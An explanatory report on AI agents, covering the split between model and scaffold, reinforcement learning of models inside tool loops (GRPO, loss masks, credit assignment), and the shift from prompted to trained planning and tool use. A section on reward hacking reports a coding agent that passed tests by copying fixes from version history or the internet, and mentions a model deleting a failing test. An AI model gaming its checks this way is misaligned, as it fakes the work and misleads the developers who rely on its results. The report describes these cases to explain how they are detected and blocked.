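# From hand-built agent scaffolding to models trained with reinforcement learning to act on their own

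## What belongs to the model and what belongs to the scaffold

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task, such as repairing software or collecting sources for a report, and uses a large language model to choose some or all of the steps. The model itself takes in text or images and returns text. Ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, passes the task to the model, runs the commands the model writes, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and stops the process at the end.

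In the early agents, from about 2022, the scaffold did much of the organising. A programmer decided the steps in advance, such as planning, then searching, then drafting, and wrote code or prompts to make the model follow them. Since late 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to train models to plan and call tools without such a script. This training adjusts a model according to how well its attempts at tasks turn out. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the shift to trained agents, describes it as a move from "pipeline-based" to "model-native" agents and traces the first step, in planning, to OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

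The words "scaffold" and "harness" have no settled meanings. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) uses both for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output. Hugging Face's glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), defines scaffolding as what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) and the harness as the code that runs the loop. But it notes that for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "harness" means everything except the model. The broader sense is more useful for comparing a model with its surroundings because it leaves nothing out.

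The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. It takes in text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word, and outputs more tokens. In *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents*, a lecture from a course on training language models, Lambert uses two requests to show the limits of a model on its own. If a user asks who the president is today, the model can answer only with what was true when its training data ended, though a single web search would fix that. If the user asks for all the research papers in a downloads folder to be moved to another folder, with dates added to their names, the model cannot do it alone. It can write the command to move the files, but another program has to run it.

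### One bug, five calls to the model

Suppose a repository (a folder with a program's source code and its history) contains a function that reads dates, and one of the repository's tests fails because the function rejects 29 February. A user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix the failing test. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how Codex handles such requests, and it would handle this one roughly as follows.

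The scaffold first puts together a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains general instructions for the particular model, a list of tools with descriptions, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, the current folder, and finally the user's request. Everything the model receives in one call is its context.

The model returns a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives arguments for it. Here the tool is the shell, which runs typed commands, and the argument is the command that starts the tests. The scaffold recognises the text as a tool call, runs the command and captures an error message that points to a line in a file of date functions. It adds the call and the error message to the end of the context and sends the full context to the model again. The model's second response is a command to print the file. Its third is an edit,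 which the scaffold applies to the file on disk. Its fourth is the test command again, and this time the tests pass. Its fifth contains no tool call, only a sentence for the user about leap days. Codex treats a message without a tool call as the end of the turn, and the loop stops.

That makes five model calls and four tool calls. Researchers call the record of such an attempt, from the request to the final outcome, a trajectory or rollout.

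The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It can edit the right line on the third call only because the scaffold has resent the error message and the file's contents. In Codex, each new prompt normally starts with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets OpenAI's servers reuse earlier computation. The prompt therefore keeps growing, and every model has a context window, which limits the total number of input and output tokens in a single call. Five calls fit easily, but Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. Past a set threshold, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items that represents it, a process called compaction.

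The loop is short; Lambert fits it into about a dozen lines of Python. A working scaffold is longer because it also has to handle errors. If the model leaves a bracket out of a tool call, for instance, the code has to return an error, try again or give up. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) counts decisions about parsing and retries as part of the harness, along with those about building the context, invoking tools, summarising and stopping.

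Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, give a compact formal version. A harness, in their definition, is three procedures: C builds the context, U carries out the model's action and updates the state, and T decides when to stop. Until T ends the run, each step t goes

c_t = C(s_t)

a_t ∼ π(· | c_t)

(o_t, s_{t+1}) ∼ U(· | s_t, a_t)

The state s_t holds the history, the files, any plan and the remaining budget. C makes the context c_t from this state. The model's output is a_t, and o_t is the observation that comes back, such as the error message. The sign ∼ means "drawn at random from", the bar means "given", and the dot stands for every possible result.

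Only the middle line involves the model, where π (pi) is its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each next output for a given context. After the failed test, the policy might give a high probability to a command to print the date file and a very low one to a closing message to the user. Hugging Face uses "policy" more loosely, for behaviour that also depends on prompts, tools and memory. In the narrow sense, the policy is the rule stored in the weights, which training changes.

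*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the model only proposes actions, which the harness then executes or blocks. This distinction matters for safety. If the model had tried to get rid of the failure by deleting the test, it would still have produced only text, and a scaffold that forbids changes to the test folder would have blocked the deletion. The paper also places the repository outside the harness, in what it calls the environment. An agent is then a model together with a scaffold, and it acts on a separate environment.

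### Five parts of a scaffold

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divide a harness into system prompt, tool interface, observation, context management and workflow. To train models in many different harnesses, they built three versions of each part, which gives 3⁵ = 243 harnesses for the same tasks. The versions show what can change around a model while the tasks stay the same.

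The system prompt is the standing instruction at the start of the context. In the bug task, it might tell the model that it is a coding agent, must stay inside the repository and should report when it has finished. Bai and colleagues kept such requirements constant but presented them as a direct instruction in one version, a description of an imaginary product in another, and a story with a role to play in the third.

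The tool interface determines which tools the model can call and what they are named. If the tools are called "execute_bash" and "file_editor", a model can guess how to run the tests and change the date function. Another version of the interface gave the working tools meaningless identifiers and mixed in tools that do nothing. The model could still make the same repair, but the names gave it almost no help.

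The scaffold returns results to the model as observations. If a test fails, the scaffold can pass on the error message unchanged or add data such as the exit code, the duration and the machine that ran the test. Both versions contain the line that identifies the bug.

Context management determines how much of the history the model still sees. The scaffold can keep everything for a five-call repair. If the search had run to two hundred calls, one of the compacting versions would have left the model with a summary and the five most recent turns, and the model would still have seen the original error message only if the summary included it.

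The workflow is the order of work that the scaffold imposes. In the free-form version, the model can start anywhere. A plan-first version requires it to write a plan before it starts working in the repository, and the strictest version adds a progress check every three steps. Much of the design of the early hand-built agents was in the workflow.

The division into five parts is a convenience, and a single function can involve several of them. In an experimental harness that Wang and colleagues built, "planning" consists of instructions, a tool for updating the plan and a rule that shows the model the current plan on every turn, so switching planning off changes the prompt, the tools and the context at once. The five parts also don't include a separate one for permissions. Zhang and colleagues instead use six interfaces, one of which, "Govern", enforces permissions and budgets and checks results.

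SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues, has a "Bash Only" setting with a minimal scaffold. Every model gets a shell and a simple loop, with no special tools, so that differences in score depend more on the models. This scaffold prescribes very little, but it still has a prompt, an interface and a stopping rule.

### Two definitions of an agent

Sang and colleagues put the contrast between scripted and trained agents into two formulas. The first defines a pipeline-based agent:

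a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

Here a is the action the agent finally takes, θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, and π_θ is the policy those weights produce. f_pipeline is the handcrafted logic around the model, which operates on the policy to produce the action.

A pipeline for the date bug might start by prompting the model for the files that look relevant. The program then opens the top three, prompts the model for a patch, applies it and runs the tests. If the tests fail, the program sends the error back for another patch, at most twice. The model does the hard part, writing the patch, but the programmer decided in advance what happens after each step.

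The second formula defines a model-native agent:

π_agent ≡ π_θ

π_agent is the rule by which the agent as a whole selects its actions, and ≡ means that the two sides are the same thing. Sang and colleagues also write the policy out as π_θ(a|s), the probability of action a given state s, with θ adjusted in training to do as well as possible on the task. In the bug example s is the request plus everything that has happened since, and a is the next command. The choice to run the tests first, or to look at one more file, now comes from the weights. Read literally, the identity leaves no room for the code that runs the command, so it fits the selection of actions better than their execution.

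In the first definition, Sang and colleagues let f_pipeline be either a workflow in code or a prompt, neither of which alters θ. Their example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user places a few worked examples before a question so that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The examples make a reasoned answer more likely only while they are in the context, because the weights stay the same. The survey treats this behaviour as fragile because the model imitates the pattern in front of it and may fail when a new question doesn't resemble the examples.

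The same holds for the bug. If the system prompt includes "reproduce the failure before you edit anything", the model is more likely to begin by running the tests. A model that hasn't been trained to do this loses the habit when the sentence is removed. If the model still runs the tests first without the sentence after further training, the behaviour has moved from f_pipeline into θ. Researchers call this internalisation, or absorption.

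### Capability, affordance and elicitation

Safety evaluators need three more terms, because they have to judge what a model could do in surroundings other than the ones they tested.

A capability is something a model can do under stated conditions, such as repairing a failing test in a Python repository when given a shell and an hour. If a claim about that capability left out the shell and the hour, it would be hard to say what result could refute it.

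An affordance is something an agent's environment lets it do. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) gives internet access as an example and recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change an AI system's affordances. In the bug task, write access to the repository is an affordance. Without it, an agent with the same weights can still find the faulty line and print a correct patch, but it can't fix the file.

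Affordances and scaffold overlap but are not the same. A plan-first workflow guides the model without expanding what it can do, a password for the company's main server only expands what it can do, and a new tool often does some of each. The limits on tools can also differ within one agent. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, covers the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

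Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. Suppose an evaluator gives the tools meaningless names and allows only two calls to the model, and the model doesn't fix the date bug. Two calls would have been too few in the run above as well, because the model wrote the edit only on the third. The evaluator then restores the clear names and allows fifty calls, and the model fixes the bug. The first result underestimated the model's ability, since its weights were the same both times.

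Every result an evaluator gets on a task like this one comes from an agent, which combines the weights with a scaffold and a set of affordances. But the result may inform a decision about the same weights when other people later put them into a different scaffold with wider permissions. With a pipeline agent, the evaluator can at least read the program to see which steps a person supplied. Reinforcement learning inside the loop changes where those steps come from. If training moves behaviour from f_pipeline into θ, does the line between model and scaffold become clearer or less clear?

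## How reinforcement learning trains a model inside its tool loop

To move a behavior from the scaffold into the weights, a developer can train the model to copy recordings of good work, or let it attempt tasks with real tools and adjust the weights according to the results. Open training reports usually describe both methods, in that order. In the second, called agentic reinforcement learning, the developer repeatedly chooses a task, runs several attempts at it, scores them, and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely.

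### Copying recorded attempts

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns by copying. The developer collects trajectories in which a person or another model did the task well, and adjusts the weights so that each recorded output becomes more probable given everything before it. A recording of the date repair would train the model to respond to the failed test with a command that prints the file, and to the file's contents with an edit.

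Such recordings are scarce. A repository's history holds the bug and the final patch, but usually not the searches, wrong guesses and test runs in between. Sang and colleagues argue that people can't fill this gap because writing out every step of a long task is too expensive and sometimes impossible. A model can generate the recordings, but then the learner trains only on what that model could do.

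Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, ran a Qwen model with 122 billion weights on 1,638 repair tasks and kept an attempt only if its patch passed the tests. That left 504 recordings, averaging 51 model outputs each. The tasks came from seven repositories, and the one with the highest success rate, moto, supplied 21% of the attempts but 37% of the recordings. Filtering for success skews the examples towards tasks that are easy for the demonstrator and excludes those it fails.

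Copying a stronger model is still a useful start. In *OpenForge RL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights to do everyday computer work, such as reading email or updating a helpdesk ticket. On the benchmark ClawEval, the untrained model solved 14.3% of the tasks on all three tries. Training it to copy 892 successful attempts by a stronger model raised this to 21.7%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 31.7%, still below the stronger model's 47.2%.

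### One step of training

Suppose the date bug is one of the training tasks. The developer needs a copy of the repository from before the fix, a container (an isolated environment with its own files) to run it in, and an automatic check of the result.

The training system starts eight containers. In each one, the same scaffold receives the same request and calls the same model weights. The attempts diverge because each output is a random draw from the policy. One attempt begins with the tests, and another opens the wrong file. The commands actually run, so the error messages in each attempt reflect the changes it has already made.

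When an attempt stops or reaches its limit, a checker scores it. Xu and colleagues apply the final patch to a fresh copy of the repository. The reward is 1 if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do, and 0 otherwise. The system then uses the eight rewards to adjust the model's weights slightly and starts the next step with the new weights.

Sang and colleagues write the aim of all this as

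θ* = arg max_θ E_{τ∼π_θ}[R(τ)]

τ (tau) is a trajectory, R(τ) is its reward, and E is the average over the trajectories that the policy π_θ produces. The best weights, θ*, are the ones that make this average as high as possible.

At first sight the trainer has no way to improve this average, since nobody can differentiate a test suite. The way round it is to look at the probability of a whole trajectory. That probability is a product of two kinds of factor: the chance that the model outputs a_t in context c_t, and the chance that the surroundings answer with o_t. Only the first kind depends on θ. When the trainer takes the logarithm and differentiates, the second kind disappears, which leaves

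∇_θ E[R(τ)] = E[ R(τ) · Σ_t ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | c_t) ]

The symbol ∇_θ stands for the direction in which to change the weights. For each attempt, the trainer finds the change that would make the model's own outputs more probable and scales it by the reward. This requires the contexts, the outputs and the final score, but not a model of how the shell or the tests work.

### Advantages from a group of attempts

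With rewards of 0 and 1, that formula makes successful attempts more likely, while failed attempts have no effect. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the reward to expect on this task, also makes failed attempts less likely. This keeps the average direction of the update the same and makes the update less noisy. The difference between an attempt's reward and the baseline is its advantage.

An older method, PPO, trains a second large network, the critic, to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, drops the critic and compares the attempts with one another. For a group of G attempts at one task with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

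Â_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation.

If two of the eight attempts at the date bug succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

More generally, if a share p of the attempts succeeds, a success gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). A lone success among eight attempts gets +2.65, while a success on a task the model solves six times out of eight gets only +0.58, so rare successes move the weights more than common ones.

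If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The weights then don't change, even though the group used as much computing time as any other. This seriously limits training on hard tasks. A model that solves a task once in a hundred tries has about an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight, and about 47% in a group of 64.

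Developers therefore choose tasks to suit the model. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran their model four times on each candidate task and kept the roughly 5,000 that it solved only some of the time. They added 1,000 tasks that it had failed every time, to keep the set from becoming too easy. Developers can also give the model temporary hints until some attempts at a hard task succeed.

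The results of Yu and colleagues are consistent with this. Copying raised the share of tasks that their model solved at least once in three tries by 12.3 points, and reinforcement learning added another 3.8. Copying raised the share solved on all three tries by 7.4 points, and reinforcement learning added another 10.0. In that experiment, reinforcement learning mostly turned occasional successes into regular ones.

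### The clipped objective and the mask

Attempts are slow, so trainers like to make several updates from one batch, or to go on collecting attempts while the weights are changing. The attempts then come from a slightly older policy than the one in training. GRPO handles this with a ratio and a limit on it. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a training report from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, prints a version of the objective. Without its extra correction for differences between the inference and training software, and with the mask that Xu and colleagues describe, it reads

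J(θ) = E[ (1/M) Σ_i Σ_k m_{i,k} · min( ρ_{i,k} Â_i , clip(ρ_{i,k}, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · Â_i ) ]

ρ_{i,k} = π_θ(y_{i,k} | y_{i,<k}) / π_old(y_{i,k} | y_{i,<k})

Here y_{i,k} is token k in the record of attempt i, and y_{i,<k} is everything before it. The ratio ρ (rho) compares the token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the weights that produced it. The function clip keeps the ratio between two bounds. The mask m is 1 or 0, and M is the number of tokens for which it is 1.

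Suppose the bounds are 0.8 and 1.2, and a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.10. Raising that probability increases the objective until it reaches 0.12. Above 0.12, the clipped term is smaller than the unclipped one and stays constant, so raising this token's probability further adds nothing to the objective. If the attempt failed, lowering the probability increases the objective until it reaches 0.08. This limits how much a single lucky attempt can change the policy before new attempts come in.

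Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a training report from NVIDIA, avoid the problem by making exactly one update from each batch of fresh attempts. The two policies in the ratio are then the same, so ρ is 1 and no clipping is needed. The researchers report that this makes training more stable, though every update requires new attempts.

The mask adapts the method to agents. The record of the date repair contains the original prompt, five model outputs, and four tool results between them. The mask is 1 on the tokens of the five outputs and 0 on everything else, including the error message and the printed file, which came from the shell. If the mask included this text from the shell, a successful attempt would also train the model to reproduce the contents of the date file. The text still influences the update because it is part of the context in which the model generated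 its next output.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) recommends building the mask during the attempt, when the software has a record of where each piece of text came from. Building it afterwards requires parsing the finished text to find the boundaries, and every family of models marks its turns differently.

The loss mask separates the tokens the model generated from those the scaffold added, so only the model's own tokens directly change its weights. The scaffold still affects the weights indirectly, because it determines the contexts in which the model generates text.

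### Credit over a long task

Every token that the model produced in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose that in one of the six failed attempts, the model ran the tests, printed the right file, identified the faulty line and then botched the edit. The update makes all of these choices less likely, including the good ones. The method still works because, over many attempts, sensible opening moves appear more often in successes than in failures, so the updates make them more likely overall.

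This averaging works less well as attempts get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this problem, called credit assignment. A written solution to a mathematics problem is roughly 500 to 30,000 tokens long, while an agent's attempt takes 10 to more than 100 turns and often 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 spoils an attempt, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

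Zhang counts 56 methods for dividing the credit more finely, all dating from January 2024 to July 2026. The simplest rewards individual steps. *Klear-AgentForge* does this for tasks with a known correct sequence of tool calls. The model gets a reward of 1 for a call only if the tool's name and every argument match the reference exactly. This provides much more frequent feedback but brings back the limits of imitation, since someone must already know a correct sequence, and the model gets no reward for a different one that works equally well.

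Other methods keep the final reward and redistribute it. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses what is known at the end of an attempt to revise the estimated value of each step. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes two advantages at each decision, one for the whole attempt and one for the single step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's output was. This method beat competing methods on simulated household and shopping tasks. The tests used models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, so it is hard to say how much the method would help a large model on a two-hundred-turn repair.

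Zhang proves that records of text, actions and rewards can leave it open whether a step helped or hurt, and no formula applied to those records can remove this limit. For example, a test machine might have a hidden setting, A or B, with equal probability. Something missing from the log makes the agent run command A on A machines and command B on B machines, and every attempt succeeds. The log would be the same whether command A works everywhere and command B only on B machines, or command B works everywhere and command A only on A machines. To find out which is true, the researcher has to restore a machine to its exact state before the command and try the other one.

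Rewarding only the outcome has an advantage that makes up for some of this. The reward doesn't depend on the order of work, so training makes any procedure that leads to a passing result more likely, including one that no programmer wrote down. Sang and colleagues regard this as the main difference from imitation.

Yu and colleagues compared 100 of their model's attempts from before reinforcement learning with 100 from after it. General shell commands fell from 22.6% to 13.9% of tool calls, replaced by calls to tools made for the particular service. In another harness, the trained model more often reread what it had written to check it. The reward depended on the result of the task, not on either habit. The model also got better at recovering from failed commands, but this remained the weakest of the abilities measured, and the researchers suspect that it needs its own training data.

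### When the reward and the task come apart

The same freedom lets the model learn procedures that the developer would reject. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns the reward without doing the intended work. In a case documented by He and colleagues, a coding agent was trained on repositories into which the dataset's makers had introduced bugs. The agent sometimes found the correct code in the repository's version history or downloaded the original source from the internet. The tests then passed and the agent received a reward of 1, the same as for a real repair.

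He and colleagues responded by hiding the version history, disabling the commands that read it, and blocking network access except to approved services. These measures removed some ways of copying the answer but left the reward unchanged, so any other way would still have earned full marks. They also do not measure what the agent had already learned about looking for ready-made solutions.

The case also shows why a high training reward is poor evidence of ability on its own. Before the fix, the reward counted copies as well as repairs, and someone had to look at the attempts to tell them apart. He and his colleagues record all attempts and use other AI agents to search them for this kind of behaviour.

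### Training through the real scaffold

Early training frameworks had the agent loop built in, so to train a model for a product such as Codex, a researcher had to write a simplified imitation of that product inside the training code. Yu and colleagues point out that the model then trains in a different scaffold from the one it is later used in. The imitation may lack the product's subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task), compaction rules or tool formats.

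*Agent Lightning* (2025) was an early system that separated the agent from the trainer. The agent ran as its own program, and the trainer received its records. Several 2026 systems go further and leave the harness completely unchanged. They rely on the requests that all such programs send to a model.

Polar, a system by Xu and colleagues, uses a proxy, a program that sits between the harness and the model. The researcher changes one setting in the harness, the model's address, so that it points to the proxy. The harness sends its request in the format of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The proxy translates the request, passes it to the model in training, and stores the exact input and output tokens and their probabilities. It then translates the answer back into the harness's format. The harness runs as it would for a customer, and the method works even if the harness's source code is secret.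 At the end, Polar assembles the stored calls into training data and attaches the reward.

The trainer used to contain copies of the code that builds the context (C), carries out actions (U) and stops the loop (T). It now runs the original code and receives only the pairs of context c_t and output a_t.

Xu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights in four harnesses, using only 293 tasks, and tested each version in its own harness on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. The score rose from 3.8% to 26.4% in Codex, but only from 34.6% to 35.2% in Qwen Code, which belongs to the same family as the model. It rose by 4.8 points in Claude Code and 6.2 points in a smaller harness called Pi. The untrained model repaired far more than 3.8% of the bugs in the other three harnesses, so much of the gain in Codex probably came from learning an unfamiliar tool format,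 which is also how Xu and colleagues explain it.

The real harness complicates the trainer's work. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes the calls that reach a proxy as fragmented, forked and often redundant. A subagent has its own history, and compaction interrupts the main one, so an attempt that involves either is no longer one continuous text. In He and colleagues' coding runs, only 36% of attempts remained a single continuous text, and the average attempt produced 2.4 training samples.

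This affects how GRPO computes its baseline. Suppose a group has one success, which the software splits into three samples, and one failure, which stays as one sample. Averaged over attempts, the baseline is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2. Averaged over samples, it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 3/4, so the success exceeds the baseline by less only because it was split. He and colleagues therefore prefer to average over attempts.

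Their own test only partly supports this. The version that averaged over samples reached a validation score of 35.0%. Changing the baseline alone lowered the score to 33.1%, but also giving every attempt equal weight in the loss raised it to 38.2%.

Real harnesses also crash and hang. Yu and colleagues set a time limit rather than a turn limit, because Codex has no setting for limiting turns and harnesses differ in what they count as a turn. They also discard attempts that end in a technical fault, because otherwise an attempt that began correctly would count as a failure if a network connection broke.

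### Why the trainer needs the exact tokens

Harnesses exchange text with the model, but the training objective is defined over tokens, and the same text can correspond to several token sequences. In an example from He and colleagues, the model may produce the word "having" as "h" and "aving". When the harness sends the conversation back on the next call, the tokenizer may split the word into "hav" and "ing" instead.

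The two token sequences look the same to a reader, but a trainer that works from the text computes the probability of "hav" followed by "ing", a sequence the model never produced, and adjusts the weights accordingly. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by the Agent Lightning team on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, connects this mismatch to unstable training. The remedy is to have the model server return the token numbers with the text, and to train on those numbers. LMSYS (2026), which develops similar software, calls this principle "token-in, token-out", meaning that the trainer must evaluate exactly the token sequence that the model received and produced.

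Small repairs by the surrounding software cause a related problem. If the model leaves out a bracket in a tool call, some servers add it before passing the call on. This helps users, but in training the corrected text hides the mistake, and the Agent Lightning team notes that the model then has no chance to unlearn it.

Compaction is harder to handle because it actually rewrites the history. Hugging Face argues that the training objective is no longer defined across such a rewrite, and suggests training only on what the model produced after the last one. In a long attempt, that could leave only a few hundred tokens to train on, out of tens of thousands. He et al. instead end the current sample at the rewrite, start a new one, and train on both. Fireworks, a company that rents out model training, does the same in its service for training through existing harnesses.

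The second solution seems better because the policy produced each output from the context it was actually given, which is all the gradient formula requires. The rewrite is an obstacle only if the trainer treats the attempt as one sequence.

Xu and colleagues found that keeping every call as a separate sample, though simpler still, was slow and risky. Over three training steps, joining the calls that formed a continuous text cut the number of samples from 1,185 to 218 and the time from 189.5 to 35.2 minutes. They also saw considerable reward hacking when they trained on separate calls and gave each one the reward for the whole attempt, which they attributed to noisy credit assignment.

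### What a realistic run involves

Yang and colleagues report the scale of such training for a fairly small model, with 30 billion weights, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. For software repair, they used the open-source harness OpenHands. Each update to the weights used 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks, or 1,024 attempts in all. An attempt could have a context of up to 256,000 tokens and up to 200 turns, so a single update could involve as many as 204,800 turns.

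Checking takes time too. In a separate training stage on programming contest problems, each update required 2,048 program runs, which occupied 384 processor cores for about seven minutes.

The choice of tasks mattered here too. Before training, they ran an intermediate version of the model 16 times on each repair task, then removed the tasks it always solved and 90% of those it never solved.

The benefit of this stage is less clear. The finished model solves 50.2% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands. Yang and colleagues also report 50.8% for a version that had practised code repair without an agent loop, and 49.8% for the version before that. Training on attempts with live tools brought no visible gain, at least on this benchmark.

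A study by He and colleagues reported a much larger gain on the same benchmark, using only about 6,000 tasks and a model of 9 billion weights. Reinforcement learning in a minimal scaffold raised the model's score from 41.8% to 56.4%. The two runs differ in model, harness and preparation, so comparing them doesn't show what caused the larger gain. One plausible factor is that Yang and colleagues' model had already been trained to imitate 125,000 recorded agent attempts at software tasks, and so had less left to learn from its own attempts.

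## Planning, tool use and self-correction: from prompts to trained behaviour

The models in those runs could already plan a repair, call a shell and react to an error message before reinforcement learning began. Language models in 2022 and 2023 did these things unreliably, and only when a programmer wrote prompts or code to make them do so.

### Planning

LLM+P, an early method from 2023, uses a language model to translate a request into PDDL, a formal language for describing a starting situation, a goal and the permitted actions. A separate, conventional planning program then searches for actions that reach the goal. Sang and colleagues consider such hybrids strong in closed settings, where someone can describe everything relevant in advance. Few open tasks come with such a description, and an error in it can spoil the plan.

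Chain-of-thought prompting, introduced in January 2022, has the model do the planning itself. A later form replaces the worked examples in the prompt with the sentence "Let's think step by step." In both forms, the reasoning is a single sequence of steps. If the model identifies the wrong function as the cause of a date bug in its second step, the third step builds on that mistake, and nothing in the method makes the model go back and correct it.

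Tree-of-thoughts prompting (2023) adds a search, in which a program prompts the model for several possible next steps, scores them and continues from the best one. The scoring often uses another call to the same model. If that branch fails, the program returns to another. For the date bug, the first level might hold the leap-year rule, the text parser and the time-zone code as suspects. If the program keeps every branch, three candidates per step over four levels come to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 steps, each of which also needs a score. Dropping low-scoring branches early saves calls but makes the result depend on the scores, which may be wrong.

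OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, does much of this within its own output. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs*, reinforcement learning taught the model to correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones, and change its approach when the current one isn't working. o1 can drop one line of reasoning and start another in the same text, without the outside code that a tree-of-thoughts program needed to store branches and switch between them.

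The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for this kind of training in January 2025. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover DeepSeek's work, describes the first model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model. The reward came entirely from fixed rules that checked whether the output matched the reference answer or the code ran correctly, and whether the output had the required format, without grading the intermediate steps.

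R1-Zero, the best-known case of learning from outcomes alone, reasoned well, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. A reward for correct answers does not penalize either fault. The final R1 needed some imitation to become a usable product, so DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, including the best of the model's own answers, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

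Many researchers had tried to reward each reasoning step separately. According to Sang and colleagues, DeepSeek found that people disagree about what makes a step correct, that step-by-step labels are expensive or noisy, and that models learn to exploit the scoring. Rewarding only the final answer doesn't require step-by-step labels.

### Tool use

A chain of thought can contain a false fact, and more reasoning won't necessarily expose it. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lets the model look things up between thoughts. Its prompt contains a few hand-written examples, each alternating thoughts, actions and observations. If asked which country a film's director comes from, the model writes that it must first find the director, then writes a search for the film. A program runs the search and adds the first sentences of the Wikipedia page to the context. The model then notes the director's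 name, searches for that person, and answers the question.

Formally, ReAct enlarges the set of actions:

Â = A ∪ L

The set A contains the actions that affect the environment, such as a search, and the set L contains all possible text. A thought is an action from L. It changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation, but it becomes part of the context, so the model's next output can build on it.

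Yao and colleagues tested the method on PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, without training it further. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt completed 71% of 134 games. The best prompt with the same actions but no thoughts completed 45%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct chose a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one article, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for plain chain-of-thought prompting.

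ReAct's results varied with the examples in the prompt. Yao and colleagues built six ALFWorld prompts from the same small set of records, and success ranged from 48% to 71%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success to the close resemblance between the examples and the test task, and denies that alternating thoughts and actions helps. Replacing words in the examples with synonyms was enough to disturb performance. The comparison with prompts that had no thoughts counts against the claim that alternation doesn't help, at least for PaLM, but both studies show how much performance depended on a few hand-picked records.

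The original ReAct experiments also included an early case of training a prompted behaviour into a model. On HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods for the smaller PaLM models, with 8 and 62 billion parameters. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned these models on 3,000 successful ReAct records, it became the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model outperformed every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

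Toolformer, which Meta published in February 2023, produced its own training examples. According to Lambert, the researchers prompted a model to insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran the calls, kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on what remained. For example, a calculator call that returns 0.75 would pass this filter if it came just before "75%" in the sentence "120 of 160 seats, or 75%, were full." The filter needs no human demonstrations, but it tests only whether a call helps predict the next few words, not whether a series of calls completes a task.

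OpenAI's o3 (2025) learned through reinforcement learning (RL) which tools to call during its reasoning and when to call them. Lambert calls this ReAct's idea scaled up with RL. The training records in *Klear-AgentForge* still follow ReAct's alternation of text and tool calls. A program still runs each search and returns the result, but the model no longer needs hand-written examples to decide whether to search again.

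AI research assistants changed in a similar way. Early AI search services such as Perplexity ran a fixed sequence that expanded the query, retrieved pages and wrote an answer. Google's first Deep Research product allowed many rounds of searching, but Sang and colleagues say an engineered pipeline still managed the rounds and the final report. OpenAI built its 2025 Deep Research product by fine-tuning a model based on o3, and that model plans the investigation itself. Sang and colleagues see two unsolved problems with such training. Rewarding the final result can reinforce correct answers reached through bad reasoning, and no simple check can score the insight in a long report.

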